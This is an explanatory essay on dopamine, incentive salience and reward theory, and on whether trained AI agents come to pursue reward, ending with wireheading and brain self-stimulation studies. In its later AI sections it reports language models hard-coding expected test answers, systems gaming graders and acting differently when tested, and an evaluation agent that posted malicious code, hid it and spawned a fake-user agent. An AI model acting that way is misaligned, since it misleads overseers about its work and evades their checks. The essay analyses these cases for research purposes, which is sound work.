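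The AI researcher Steven Byrnes emphasises timing in the essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. In the Dead Sea experiment, the lever withdrew after about eight seconds and the salt arrived immediately. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to a food or water dispenser and open a flap. Balleine noticed in 1992 that rats that had learned while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but did not open the flap. Opening the flap is also an action, so the contrast between cues and actions can't fully explain the difference. The smell of food at the flap might have affected the rats, but a more careful experiment in 1995 confirmed that incentive learning matters more for actions further from the reward.

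Byrnes suggests that the brain makes two kinds of forecast. The first is a general forecast of how well things will go, which an animal learns from experience and which can reach far ahead. The second kind predicts particular bodily events, such as salt in the mouth, only a few seconds ahead. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to these short-range forecasts according to what the body needs. The salt lever would trigger a forecast of salt, and the inborn circuits would assign it a positive value if the rat was short of sodium. A lever several steps away from a drink would trigger only the general forecast, which reflects thirst only if the rat has learned to factor it in.

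In the equation from Zhang and colleagues, κ changes only r, the reward associated with the present cue, and leaves V(s′), the value the animal has learned for later events, unchanged. This similarly implies that a bodily change should affect the last step before a reward immediately, but earlier steps only after new learning. That fits the difference between the flap and the lever, although the model was meant for cues, not actions.

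### Drugs that strengthen the pull

If κ depends on the state of the brain, a drug that acts on dopamine should change how strongly a cue motivates an animal, even if the animal learns nothing new. Experimenters have tested this with rats that learned to press a lever for sugar and, separately, learned that a sound predicts sugar. When the sound is played while the rats can press the lever but can't earn sugar, they press faster for a while.

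Injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which releases dopamine there, makes these bursts of pressing much larger. It does not increase pressing between sounds or during a sound that predicts nothing. Dopamine stays high throughout the session, but the extra pressing starts and stops with the roughly 30-second cue. If the drug simply made rats more energetic, or made them expect more sugar from each press, they should have pressed more all the time.

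Zhang and colleagues also describe recordings from the ventral pallidum in rats that had learned a sequence of two cues followed by sugar. The first cue signals that sugar is coming, so it carries most of the information. The second cue adds little, but the sugar comes right after it, and the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often during this cue. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the first cue has a salience of 0.9 in the model, whatever κ is. The second cue has a salience of κ, so doubling κ raises it from 1 to 2.

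Normally the neurons responded most to the first cue, as expected if they track predictions. After amphetamine, their response to the second cue grew relative to the first, while their response to the sugar stayed the same. The shift appeared the first time the drugged rats encountered the cue, before they could have learned that anything had changed. The result supports the κ model only if the second cue is the more "wanted" one, as the nose pokes suggest.

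Repeated large doses of amphetamine had a similar effect. A month after the doses, the rats' neurons still responded more to the second cue, and another dose strengthened the effect. Neuroscientists call this lasting over-reaction *sensitisation*. It grows during the first weeks after an animal stops taking a drug and can last for years.

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that sensitisation explains much of addiction. On their theory, drugs make some people's dopamine systems react too strongly to drugs and drug cues, so they "want" the drug more and more without liking it more. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, often after a reminder of the drug. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they defend the theory against rivals that attribute addiction to withdrawal, habit or weak control of impulses. Critics also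 question whether craving matters in addiction and whether addiction is ever truly compulsive.

Some of the best human evidence comes from the side effects of Parkinson's drugs that directly stimulate certain dopamine receptors. Berridge reports that 15% or more of patients who take them, especially at high doses, develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex, pursue hobbies or take too much of their medicine. These patients were unlikely to become addicts before treatment, and the compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce or stop the drug. The patients do not seem to enjoy the activities more than before. However, the drugs could also distort what patients learn from winning and losing, so the compulsions alone don't show that dopamine directly strengthens motivation.

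### Is dopamine a teacher or a motivator?

Many researchers think that dopamine mainly drives learning. In a 2012 passage quoted by Robinson and Berridge, Roy Wise argues that a drug's reinforcing effects yesterday produce the craving for it today. On this view, a burst of dopamine causes the brain to update its stored values, and those values later motivate behavior.

A 2025 paper, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, extends the teaching role to dopamine that accompanies movement. An action prediction error is the difference between what an animal does and how strongly its brain predicted that action. If the brain gave a left turn a probability of 20% and the animal turns left, the error is 0.8. After many left turns, the prediction might rise to 95% and the error fall to 0.05. This signal strengthens whatever the animal did, whether or not a reward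 followed, and so builds habits. A burst of dopamine during movement that looks like a push to act may therefore be making the same action more likely next time instead.

Effort, which researchers often treat as a sign of motivation, also affects learning. *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* (2026) reports that people adapt faster to improved rewards when they have worked hard for them, and that blocking dopamine D2 receptors disrupts this effect.

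Other recent work supports a more direct role for dopamine in motivation. *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that dopamine medication makes people with Parkinson's disease less likely to avoid demanding mental tasks, even when no explicit reward is offered. *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* (2026) reports two experiments, with 42 and 22 participants, in which people made reaching movements. They moved more vigorously when a reward was more likely. When they received feedback during a movement, their vigour changed almost immediately, in proportion to the prediction error. The researchers measured movement and inferred dopamine's role, but the result suggests that a signal known for its role in learning can also affect an action already under way.

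Dopamine's best-known signals last for seconds, but motivation can rise and fall over hours. A 2026 study of monkeys, *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, found that dopamine also carries information about slow changes in how well the animals perform. This correlation doesn't establish that dopamine causes the changes.

Dopamine probably both teaches and motivates, as McClure and colleagues proposed. Teaching alone doesn't explain why amphetamine strengthens a rat's response to a cue before the rat has had another reward, and motivation alone doesn't explain why low doses of pimozide work gradually, as withholding a reward does. McClure and colleagues were less successful in equating "wanting" with a stored value, which can't explain why the salt lever suddenly became attractive.

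### The missing gain in AI training

The learned part of incentive salience has a fairly close counterpart in AI. If a coding model earned reward in training whenever its program passed a set of tests, test files and error messages might come to influence its behaviour more than other things it reads. Training would then determine which features attract the model, and the rest of the context would determine how strongly. The model might concentrate on passing the tests when a task mentions automatic scoring, and pay less attention to them when a user asks how the code works.

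The comparison fails for κ. In the theory, κ is a *gain*, a factor that strengthens or weakens the effect of what an animal has learned, and it acts at the moment of choice. A reward used only in training can teach the model but can't motivate it in this way, because the model has already acted when the algorithm receives the reward. Once training ends, increasing the reward would have no effect, whereas amphetamine makes a rat respond more strongly to a cue it already knows.

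Most chatbots do have one adjustable gain. Engineers can divide a model's preferences by a number called the *temperature* before the model picks its next token. The agent in the earlier example, with preferences of 0.5 and −0.5, chose action A about 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, both preferences double and the figure rises to 88%. But temperature scales all preferences alike, much as Hull's general drive energised all habits. An appetite for salt makes only salt and its cues more attractive. And because engineers set the temperature, it doesn't depend on anything the model lacks or has received.

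A change of context can have a more specific effect. A model that normally refuses to delete files may readily delete them once a user explains that they are duplicates. This resembles the salt lever's sudden change from bad to good, since the model's behavior changes while its weights stay the same. But the model uses what it learned about files and instructions, whereas the rats had never learned that salt is good for an animal short of it. If Byrnes is right, they relied on an inborn circuit that responds to the body's needs. Language models have no body to signal such needs, and ordinary training does not add a substitute.

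Engineers could build such a gain into a system, as Shuvaev and colleagues did when they gave their networks an input for each need. They could also strengthen one internal feature of a language model while it answers, which would be closer to how amphetamine strengthens the response to a cue. In both cases the gain would come from an addition to the system, not from the training reward.

A network might still develop a gain of its own if responding more strongly in some contexts led to more reward. Researchers could look for one by adapting the salt experiment. They would change the model's context while keeping its weights fixed, and check whether one kind of goal became more influential while others stayed the same.

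## Is reward the agent's aim or only its teacher?

A rat that presses a lever for sugar has learned from the sugar and also come to want it. AI researchers agree that a system in training learns from reward, but they disagree about whether it also comes to want reward. Much of the argument since 2022 has been about Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

### Turner's argument

Turner argued against the idea that a sufficiently capable system will try to maximise its reward simply because engineers trained it with reward. Textbooks encourage this idea by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical signal. Turner, who has a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, once believed it too.

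Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. This definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so an agent could meet it without having any explicit idea of reward.

When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste produces a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would get stronger too. Turner accepts that someone could come to care about reward for its own sake in this way, but a reward doesn't create thoughts about reward where there were none.

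Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which has no pleasant associations. Suppose the robot that puts rubbish in a bin works out that a person's button controls its training. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again. Turner asks why a robot that has learned to care about rubbish would want that.

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours agents that go to red objects as much as agents that pursue reward. Evolution also selected humans for passing on their genes, yet they do not make that their main aim.

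Another objection comes from proofs that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. If an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, the algorithm would eventually send the agent there to take it. Turner argues that the proofs depend on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action, which would soon destroy an agent in the real world.

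Turner also argues that engineers should ask what each reward will build in the agent, rather than treat the reward function as a description of which outcomes are good. Turner thinks this applies to any algorithm that uses reward to make local changes to an agent. But the prediction that trained agents won't mainly pursue reward may depend on the algorithm, and in 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the usual methods for training language models.

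### What an update strengthens

The essay originally said that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this as a general claim and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Suppose an agent decides whether to give answer A by looking at two features. The first, x₁, equals 1 if the answer solves the user's problem, and the second, x₂, equals 1 if the grader would approve of it. Otherwise they equal 0. The agent gives the answer with probability

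P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)).

The agent starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so approval doesn't affect its choices. When both features equal 1, it gives the answer 73% of the time. If it gives the answer and the reward exceeds the baseline by 1, a policy-gradient update with a learning rate of 1 adds 1 − P(A), or about 0.27, to both weights. Approval now affects the agent's choices, even though it didn't affect the choice that was rewarded.

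An update can therefore strengthen the agent's response to something it had represented but not acted on. It can do this for the grader's approval only if the network represents that approval. A simple robot may have no such representation, but a language model was trained on a lot of text about how companies train AI. In 2022 Turner acknowledged not having analysed systems that start as language models. Turner later dropped one of the original arguments because these models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward.

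### The task, the reward or both

In a comment on Turner's essay, Byrnes pointed out that reward is perfectly correlated with itself. If completing the task brought reward in the first few examples, an agent might come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both. Byrnes thinks it is generally hard to predict which.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more confident. He argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, should therefore favour the pursuit of reward over time. Lukas Finnveden added that small differences between the task and the reward are enough for this to happen. A system that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better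 by working out what the rater will like.

The agent with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose that approved answers earn more than the baseline and others earn less.

| Answer the agent gives | Weight on solving the problem | Weight on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem, and the grader approves | Rises | Rises |
| Doesn't solve it, but the grader approves | No change | Rises |
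| Solves it, but the grader disapproves | Falls | No change |

If the grader never makes mistakes, only the first row occurs, and the two weights rise together. Each mistake increases the weight on approval relative to the weight on solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training on outcomes might encourage reward seeking for a similar reason: keeping track of the grader helps a model earn reward under almost any reward function.

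The order in which the agent learns also matters. If w₁ had reached 5 before the agent had any representation of the grader, the agent would give the answer more than 99% of the time, and an update would add less than 0.01 to w₂. An established habit of solving problems could then leave little for reward to change. Language models learn about graders before this training starts, so they are less likely to be protected in this way.

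Other factors could also keep training from producing an agent that pursues reward. Byrnes mentioned *regularisation*, techniques that discourage some solutions even when they earn slightly more reward. An agent may also settle on a goal before it has explored enough to discover that pursuing reward would earn more reward. And a capable agent that already wants to do its task might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as people avoid addictive drugs. Christiano replied that incomplete exploration gives no reason to expect an agent to learn the task instead of the reward, unless the two match perfectly in practice.

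Christiano thought that humans were weak evidence for Turner's view. People learn from reward without pursuing only reward, but he thought their brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward. People's fear of death and their hopes for their children do not look like simple products of learning from an innate reward. He considered the comparison with evolution a much stronger argument for Turner's view.

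Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a trained agent's aim, which was worth establishing when many people assumed that it would by definition. But it doesn't show that reward is unlikely to become the aim of a system that understands its grader and often meets cases in which the grader is wrong. Turner noticed part of this problem in 2022. When an agent trains on many tasks, a skill such as maze-solving gets stronger only on the tasks that use it, but thoughts about reward could get stronger on all of them.

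### When a model exploits its tests

Language models now often pass programming tests by writing the expected answers into the program. When several people asked Turner whether this refuted the essay, Turner said it did not, because since 2016 "reward hacking" has meant both finding an unintended way to satisfy a badly specified task and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Turner thinks nearly all the known cases are of the first kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar distinction and doesn't count a rote habit of writing in the expected answers as pursuit of reward.

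The distinction is sound, but it is about the model's motive, which we can't infer from the exploit alone. A model might write in the answers out of habit, because it wants the tests to pass, or because it wants a high score. Its written reasoning may not show which of these is true either. Turner points out that a model that mentions "reward" might be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way AI systems talk in its training text.

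Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not by itself produce a system that reliably prefers reward to completing its task. But since 2022 Turner has come to think such systems are more likely, partly because language models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward and may act on it.

A reward can teach a system the wrong behaviour whether or not the system ends up wanting the reward itself. *Reward Function Design*, a later essay by Byrnes, uses the term "outer misalignment" for reward functions that give points for behaviour the programmer didn't want, as happened with the boat that circled instead of racing.

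Christiano returned to the problem in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his warning that training on people's ratings encourages systems to get a high score rather than to help, and that they are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants.

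One of Christiano's examples came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainers obstructed it, it hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request. This behaviour is alarming, but we can't tell from it whether the agent wanted reward, because an agent that wanted only to complete the challenge might have done the same.

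In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. The two-weight example suggests one reason better graders might not be enough. They would remove the grading mistakes that favour approval over solving the problem, but correct grading can also make a model respond more to approval.

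### Algorithms that search for reward

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that Turner's restriction leaves out many of the algorithms that matter most. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. A network estimates which positions are promising, and the search uses those estimates to save time. With enough searching, the program would reach the ends of the games, where the rules determine who won, and errors in the estimates would no longer affect its choice of move. Gwern therefore says that the whole system optimises the reward, and that the network only reduces the computation needed.

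In support, Gwern cites Go and chess programs that use this kind of search and were rewarded for winning, not for the margin of victory. When ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make victory more certain. Turner would accept Gwern's description if most of the system's strength came from searching over the actual reward. But Turner thinks most of the strength comes from the learned estimates, which could lead the system to pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces.

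Gwern also argues that policy-gradient training can itself produce an agent that pursues reward. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose the left lever. If training then stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing the left one.

Suppose a network with memory sees its past rewards and trains while the reward keeps moving between the levers. After training stops, it might choose the wrong lever about five times when the reward moves and then abruptly switch, without any change to its weights. The algorithm that trained it did no planning, but the network has learned to work out which lever gives the reward. If it also had an input that showed this directly, it could learn to switch without first choosing the wrong lever.

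This is a good argument against the claim that a model-free algorithm can produce only habits. But the network with a memory responds to the rewards it observes. After training stops, no algorithm uses those rewards to change the weights. If an experimenter showed the network false scores, it would presumably follow them. Gwern also notes that a much simpler rule, which switches levers after enough losses, could replace the network. So switching levers does not by itself show that a system has reward as a goal.

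The answer to whether reward is an aim therefore depends on how it can enter the agent's choices:

| Agent | How reward affects its choices | Does it pursue reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient network that doesn't observe its rewards | Through past updates | Disputed between Turner and Christiano |
| Network that observes its past rewards | As information about which actions pay | It can learn to pursue the score it observes |
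| Planner that can apply the reward rule to imagined outcomes | The search compares the rewards themselves | Yes, if it searches far enough |
| Planner that has only learned estimates of reward | Through what the estimates have come to represent | Not necessarily |

AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could fully run, maximises reward by definition. Turner accepts this but denies that real systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

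### An agent and the process that edits its desires

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that learns how the world works and learns to predict reward, then chooses actions that it predicts will go well. When planning, it can't look up the reward for an imagined outcome, so it has to rely on estimates learned from experience. Byrnes, who wrote the piece, thinks human brains work roughly like this, and that engineers might build very capable AI the same way.

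Byrnes describes such a system as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The demon is a simple learning process that receives the reward signal but doesn't understand the world. If the agent's desire for a situation is 10 and the reward is −5, the demon reduces the desire. It can't tell what caused the disappointment, so it adjusts the agent's desire for whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

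The agent and the demon together form a system that maximises reward, but the agent acts on its desires. These could include a desire for reward, since a sufficiently capable agent can know that its reward signal exists. Byrnes distinguishes a weak desire for more reward, other things being equal, from a desire for reward and nothing else. Byrnes suggests that almost all people have at most something like the weak desire, because they were also thinking about food, friendship and much else when rewards arrived.

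Two features of the learning process would make an agent less likely to desire reward. First, learning may give most of the credit to events slightly before the reward, and the reward signal itself comes too late for that. Second, learning stops once the agent predicts a reward correctly. For example, a child learns that eating sweets predicts certain rewards, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict them equally well. Because eating sweets already predicts the rewards, there is no prediction error, and the person doesn't start to want the brain signals. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*, and Byrnes calls it "finders keepers".

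Blocking protects only desires that the agent acquired first and that predict reward well. If the agent later finds that its predictions are often wrong, the learning process starts making changes again, and a thought about the reward signal could then get some of the credit. So Byrnes says that an agent might or might not want to take control of its reward.

The demon's simple methods also produce conflicting desires. The same plan can seem attractive when the agent thinks about it one way and unattractive when it thinks about it another way, much as a person can want both to start the day early and to stay in bed. Such an agent has no single goal that an engineer could compare with the reward function.

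The example of people is only partly reassuring. Turner notes that most people who were not very hungry would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, they would be choosing as a reward optimizer does. Turner doubts that pleasure is the reward signal, so the comparison depends on what reward corresponds to in a person.

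### What reward corresponds to in people

In reinforcement learning theory, reward has to be both a simple signal that changes what an agent has learned and the thing the agent is ultimately trying to get. It is hard to find anything in people that fits both descriptions. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, calls this the puzzle of reward.

Much of neuroscience implicitly treats reward as a set of innate signals that food, sex and injury trigger. These signals are simple enough for temporal-difference learning to use. But if such reward is also what people ultimately want, then science, love and great achievements matter to them only as ways to get more of it. Most people would deny this, and many try to resist activities like compulsive scrolling that seem to provide little besides this kind of reward.

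In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin accepts innate reward signals but doesn't treat them as a person's ultimate aim. The paper defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable when learning what else to value. Food and some kinds of social contact have value from the start, while ice cream, books and particular friendships gain it through experience. The definition needs the word "innate" because learned values also affect what people learn next.

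Butlin asked whether AI systems meant to serve people should aim to give them lives high in this kind of reward. If friendship and progress in learning are innately rewarding, such a life might include close relationships, knowledge and achievement as well as plenty of food. But the computer scientist Andrew Barto concluded that the agent in the theory corresponds to something inside a person's mind, because an animal's brain has to generate its own reward. Butlin is less optimistic about what the theory allows, because direct brain stimulation could then provide a high-reward life, which many philosophers would not consider a good one.

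People may not have a single reward function. Most researchers accept that the brain has several systems for learning values, and these might use different rewards. Butlin also takes seriously the possibility that reinforcement learning is a poor model of how people come to value things.

Juechems and Summerfield offer a second answer to the puzzle, arguing that people acquire goals and experience progress towards them as reward. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory of bodily needs, reward is a reduction in distance from a set point. Juechems and Summerfield extend this theory to things like money, health and social status.

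On this account, a student decides to become a lawyer, and getting into law school is then rewarding because it brings that goal closer. The student doesn't first compare every possible career by its total future reward.

Juechems and Summerfield support their theory with an experiment in which people managed a virtual zoo. Players chose between lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on how many they had of the scarcer animal. Someone with two lions and six elephants earned two units, so another elephant was worth nothing until the player had more lions. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of how many animals the player had in total. Another region tracked the imbalance itself. This suggests the brain can represent distance from a goal, but the experimenters supplied the goal and paid people to pursue it.

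It is harder to explain where people's own goals come from. In reinforcement learning theory, agents choose goals because reaching them brings reward. But that explanation is circular if reward is just progress towards a goal. Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people set their goals. They suggest that simple needs may lead to more complicated goals, that friends and advertising have an influence, and that the process is partly arbitrary.

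*Subjective functions* (2025) describes a way to build artificial agents that choose their own goals. An agent gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal it chose and 0 otherwise. Choosing a goal is also a decision, so the agent learns which goals are worth choosing. But it needs some standard for judging goals, and the method leaves open where that standard comes from. An agent built this way can also pursue a bad goal for too long.

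### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx proposes that an innate reward signal is evidence about the mind's aim rather than the aim itself. The mind uses the signal to estimate *basic value*, the quantity it tries to get more of. De Font-Reaulx compares this to vision, in which a person uses light on the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgment is about the distance rather than the light.

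In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the same number, r, that defines success. De Font-Reaulx adds an unknown parameter, θ. When an agent takes action a in situation s and ends up in situation s′, the basic value of what happened is u_θ(s, a, s′). The agent doesn't observe this value. It receives an observation o, such as a sweet taste, whose probability depends on θ, and uses it to revise its beliefs about θ.

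Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a new food is good for it. Good foods taste sweet 80% of the time and other foods 40%. If the food tastes sweet, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is good to 67%:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67.

If the agent knows that someone has added saccharin, the taste would be sweet either way, so the estimate stays at 50%. Beliefs can also change values without any new signal from the body. In De Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less. By the same reasoning, a rational agent would have no reason to stimulate its own reward signal, because doing so would only give it misleading evidence.

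An agent doesn't have to calculate these probabilities to learn basic value. It could put the observation o into the usual temporal-difference rule in place of the reward r. If the agent stores a separate value for each situation, its estimates still converge on the correct ones, provided that the signal is right on average. In symbols, the condition is

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′),

where θ* is the true value of θ. If an apple is worth 2 and its taste gives a signal of 1 or 3 equally often, the agent's estimate settles around 2. If cake is worth 1 but gives a signal that averages 3, the estimate settles around 3 and the agent keeps preferring cake. More experience doesn't help, because the error is in the signal. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar case, in which the agent's true aim is healthy eating but its signal responds to sugar.

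The proposal resembles Keramati and Gutkin's idea that taste predicts what food will do for the body, but basic value doesn't have to be bodily. It also avoids the circularity in the goal-based account, because a person's goals can change with new evidence while the quantity they are trying to estimate stays the same.

It is less clear what could make an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, which is to determine how strongly a person is motivated. An imaginary man called Kurt pursues holiness, and psychologists could explain his behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy. That seems right as psychology, but the convergence result assumes that a true θ* exists, and in Kurt's case there may be nothing for his estimates to converge on.

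The agent also needs to know how its signals relate to basic value before it can recognise misleading ones. In the saccharin example, it already knew how often good foods taste sweet. If the signals were its only source of information about value, it could never discover that they were biased. De Font-Reaulx's theory therefore requires another source, such as innate expectations about what is valuable.

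Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, has a similar structure. The AI system doesn't know the reward function it is supposed to serve, and treats a person's behaviour as evidence about it. The standard training algorithm for a language model, however, has no variable for what the grader was trying to measure, so a wrong answer that scores 1 changes the model as if it deserved that score. The model may still learn that graders make mistakes, but the update doesn't make it treat the score as evidence about what people wanted.

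## Wireheading: would a trained agent seize its own reward signal?

An animal normally can't trigger its own reward signal directly. It has to find food or water, and its brain then produces the signal. In the 1950s psychologists implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current themselves. These experiments later gave wireheading its name, and they come closer than any others to showing what an animal does when it controls its own reward.

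### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The discovery was an accident. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir of one of the two discoverers, quotes his account. Olds was aiming an electrode at a region involved in sleep, missed, and gave the rat a mild shock whenever it went to one corner of a box. The rat kept going back. By the second day, Olds could steer it almost anywhere by giving it a shock for each step in the right direction. After a day without food, the rat ran in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms and a shock halfway along the right one. It learned to go to that point and stop, and never went on to the food.

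Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would press a lever to send electric current into their own brains. The first rat learned this within five minutes and then pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single shock from the experimenter started it pressing again.

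The effect depended on where the electrode was. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described an early test of 76 electrodes in different parts of the brain. Rats sought the current from 36 of them, avoided it from 11 and were indifferent to the rest. The rate of pressing also varied:

| Where the current went | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| No current | About 25 in the first hour, then 5 or fewer |
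| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Part of the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |

To measure how much the rats would put up with for stimulation, Olds placed a lever at each end of a box with an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross the grid to get more. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to their feet for stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food did for a meal.

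Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus never seemed to have enough stimulation and pressed the lever for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain seemed to reach a limit. One that pressed 1,000 times in its daily hour pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

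At some sites, bodily needs also affected how much the rats pressed. Hunger made some rats press faster. A castrated rat with an electrode at a different site pressed for a weak current after an injection of testosterone, but ignored a current more than three times as strong when its hormone levels were low. The current was therefore not always a substitute for ordinary rewards, and in some places it seems to have acted on the same systems that make food or sex rewarding.

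Rats learned where to get brain stimulation and would go there without first receiving any. In a maze experiment by Olds, rats ran to a pedal that stimulated their brains. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and about 12 seconds on the fourth, although they had received no current since the day before. This is evidence against the idea that each shock only creates an urge for the next, which the rats' quick loss of interest when the current stopped might suggest.

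### People with electrodes

In the 1960s and early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave several patients buttons that sent current into their brains. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes a 24-year-old man known as B-19, whom Heath was treating for depression and for being gay, the latter in what the field now regards as an unethical experiment. In one three-hour session B-19 pressed the button some 1,500 times, about once every seven seconds, and he protested strongly when the session ended. Heath reported that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth.

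Berridge later reviewed the records and came to doubt this. According to Gizmodo, he noticed that B-19 never said the current felt great, and reasoned that a button that gave great pleasure should not need pressing so often. The second point is weak, because people eat peanuts one after another and enjoy them. The first is stronger, though it relies on what Heath chose to write down. In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Berridge says the current made B-19 intensely sexually aroused, which would explain the pressing at least as well as pleasure would.

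Other patients gave mixed reports. *Physical Control of the Mind*, a book by the physiologist José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. His favourite button made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. More than a decade after B-19's case, a woman who stimulated herself compulsively said the current felt good but made her feel guilty and anxious. She neglected her family and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

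In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, his 1963 paper on two patients, Heath himself concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. In the more recent German trial that included the man who decided to visit Cologne's cathedral, patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on.

These reports come from a few people with serious illnesses, whose electrodes were in different places, and they don't rule out that some electrodes cause real pleasure. But they show that someone can work hard to control a reward signal without clearly enjoying it, so the rats' pressing doesn't prove that they were in bliss.

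### What each view predicts

Suppose an agent knows it can access its own reward signal. The views of reward in the earlier sections lead to different predictions about what it will do.

| What reward is to the agent | Before it has used the channel | After it has used the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Relief of a need | Uses it if a need is high and it expects relief | Stops when the need is met and returns when the need does |
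| Pleasure | Takes control as soon as it learns that it can | Continues while nothing else is more pleasant |
| A source of incentive | Feels little attraction, even if it knows what the channel does | Feels a strong attraction, especially near cues for the channel |
| Evidence about value | Has no reason to use it | Discounts any signal it has faked |

The first prediction holds only if the agent's action changes the underlying need. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, if each press of a lever raised an animal's level by one unit, an animal at level 6 with a set point of 10 would press four times and then stop, because a fifth press would be punishing. An agent that could write any number into its reward signal would leave the need unchanged, so it would have no reason to stop. Even an agent that did satisfy the need would return if the need kept growing back. In Metoyer's experiment, an action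 that reset the agents' needs almost entirely displaced the task.

The rats' behavior matched the first prediction only at some electrode sites. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down as if they had had enough, but those with electrodes in the hypothalamus did not. Drive theory already had trouble explaining why rats liked to switch on electrodes that also made them eat.

Experiments on rats can't settle whether the pleasure view or the incentive view is right, because no one can tell a rat what a lever will do before it has pressed one. Olds found that rats began to search eagerly after their first stimulation, sniffing in the corners and handling whatever was in their way until they stepped on the pedal again. Both views predict this. They make different predictions about an agent that knows what its reward channel does but has never used it, so testing them requires human subjects.

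### Knowing about a drug and having taken it

Most adults know that heroin or cocaine would probably feel very good, but most don't seek out either drug. Many people who have taken one repeatedly do, sometimes giving up a great deal to get it. If people simply pursued whatever they expected to be most pleasant, knowing how good the drug would probably feel should be enough to make them seek it.

A defender of the pleasure view can reasonably reply that drugs are illegal, expensive and dangerous, so someone weighing a lifetime's pleasure and pain might sensibly avoid them. People who try drugs may also differ from those who don't. Both points weaken a comparison between users and everyone else, but they do less to explain how one person changes. Someone who has smoked for ten years usually knows more about the dangers than they did before their first cigarette, yet wants a cigarette far more.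 And selection can't explain the rats' behavior, because the experimenters chose which rats got electrodes.

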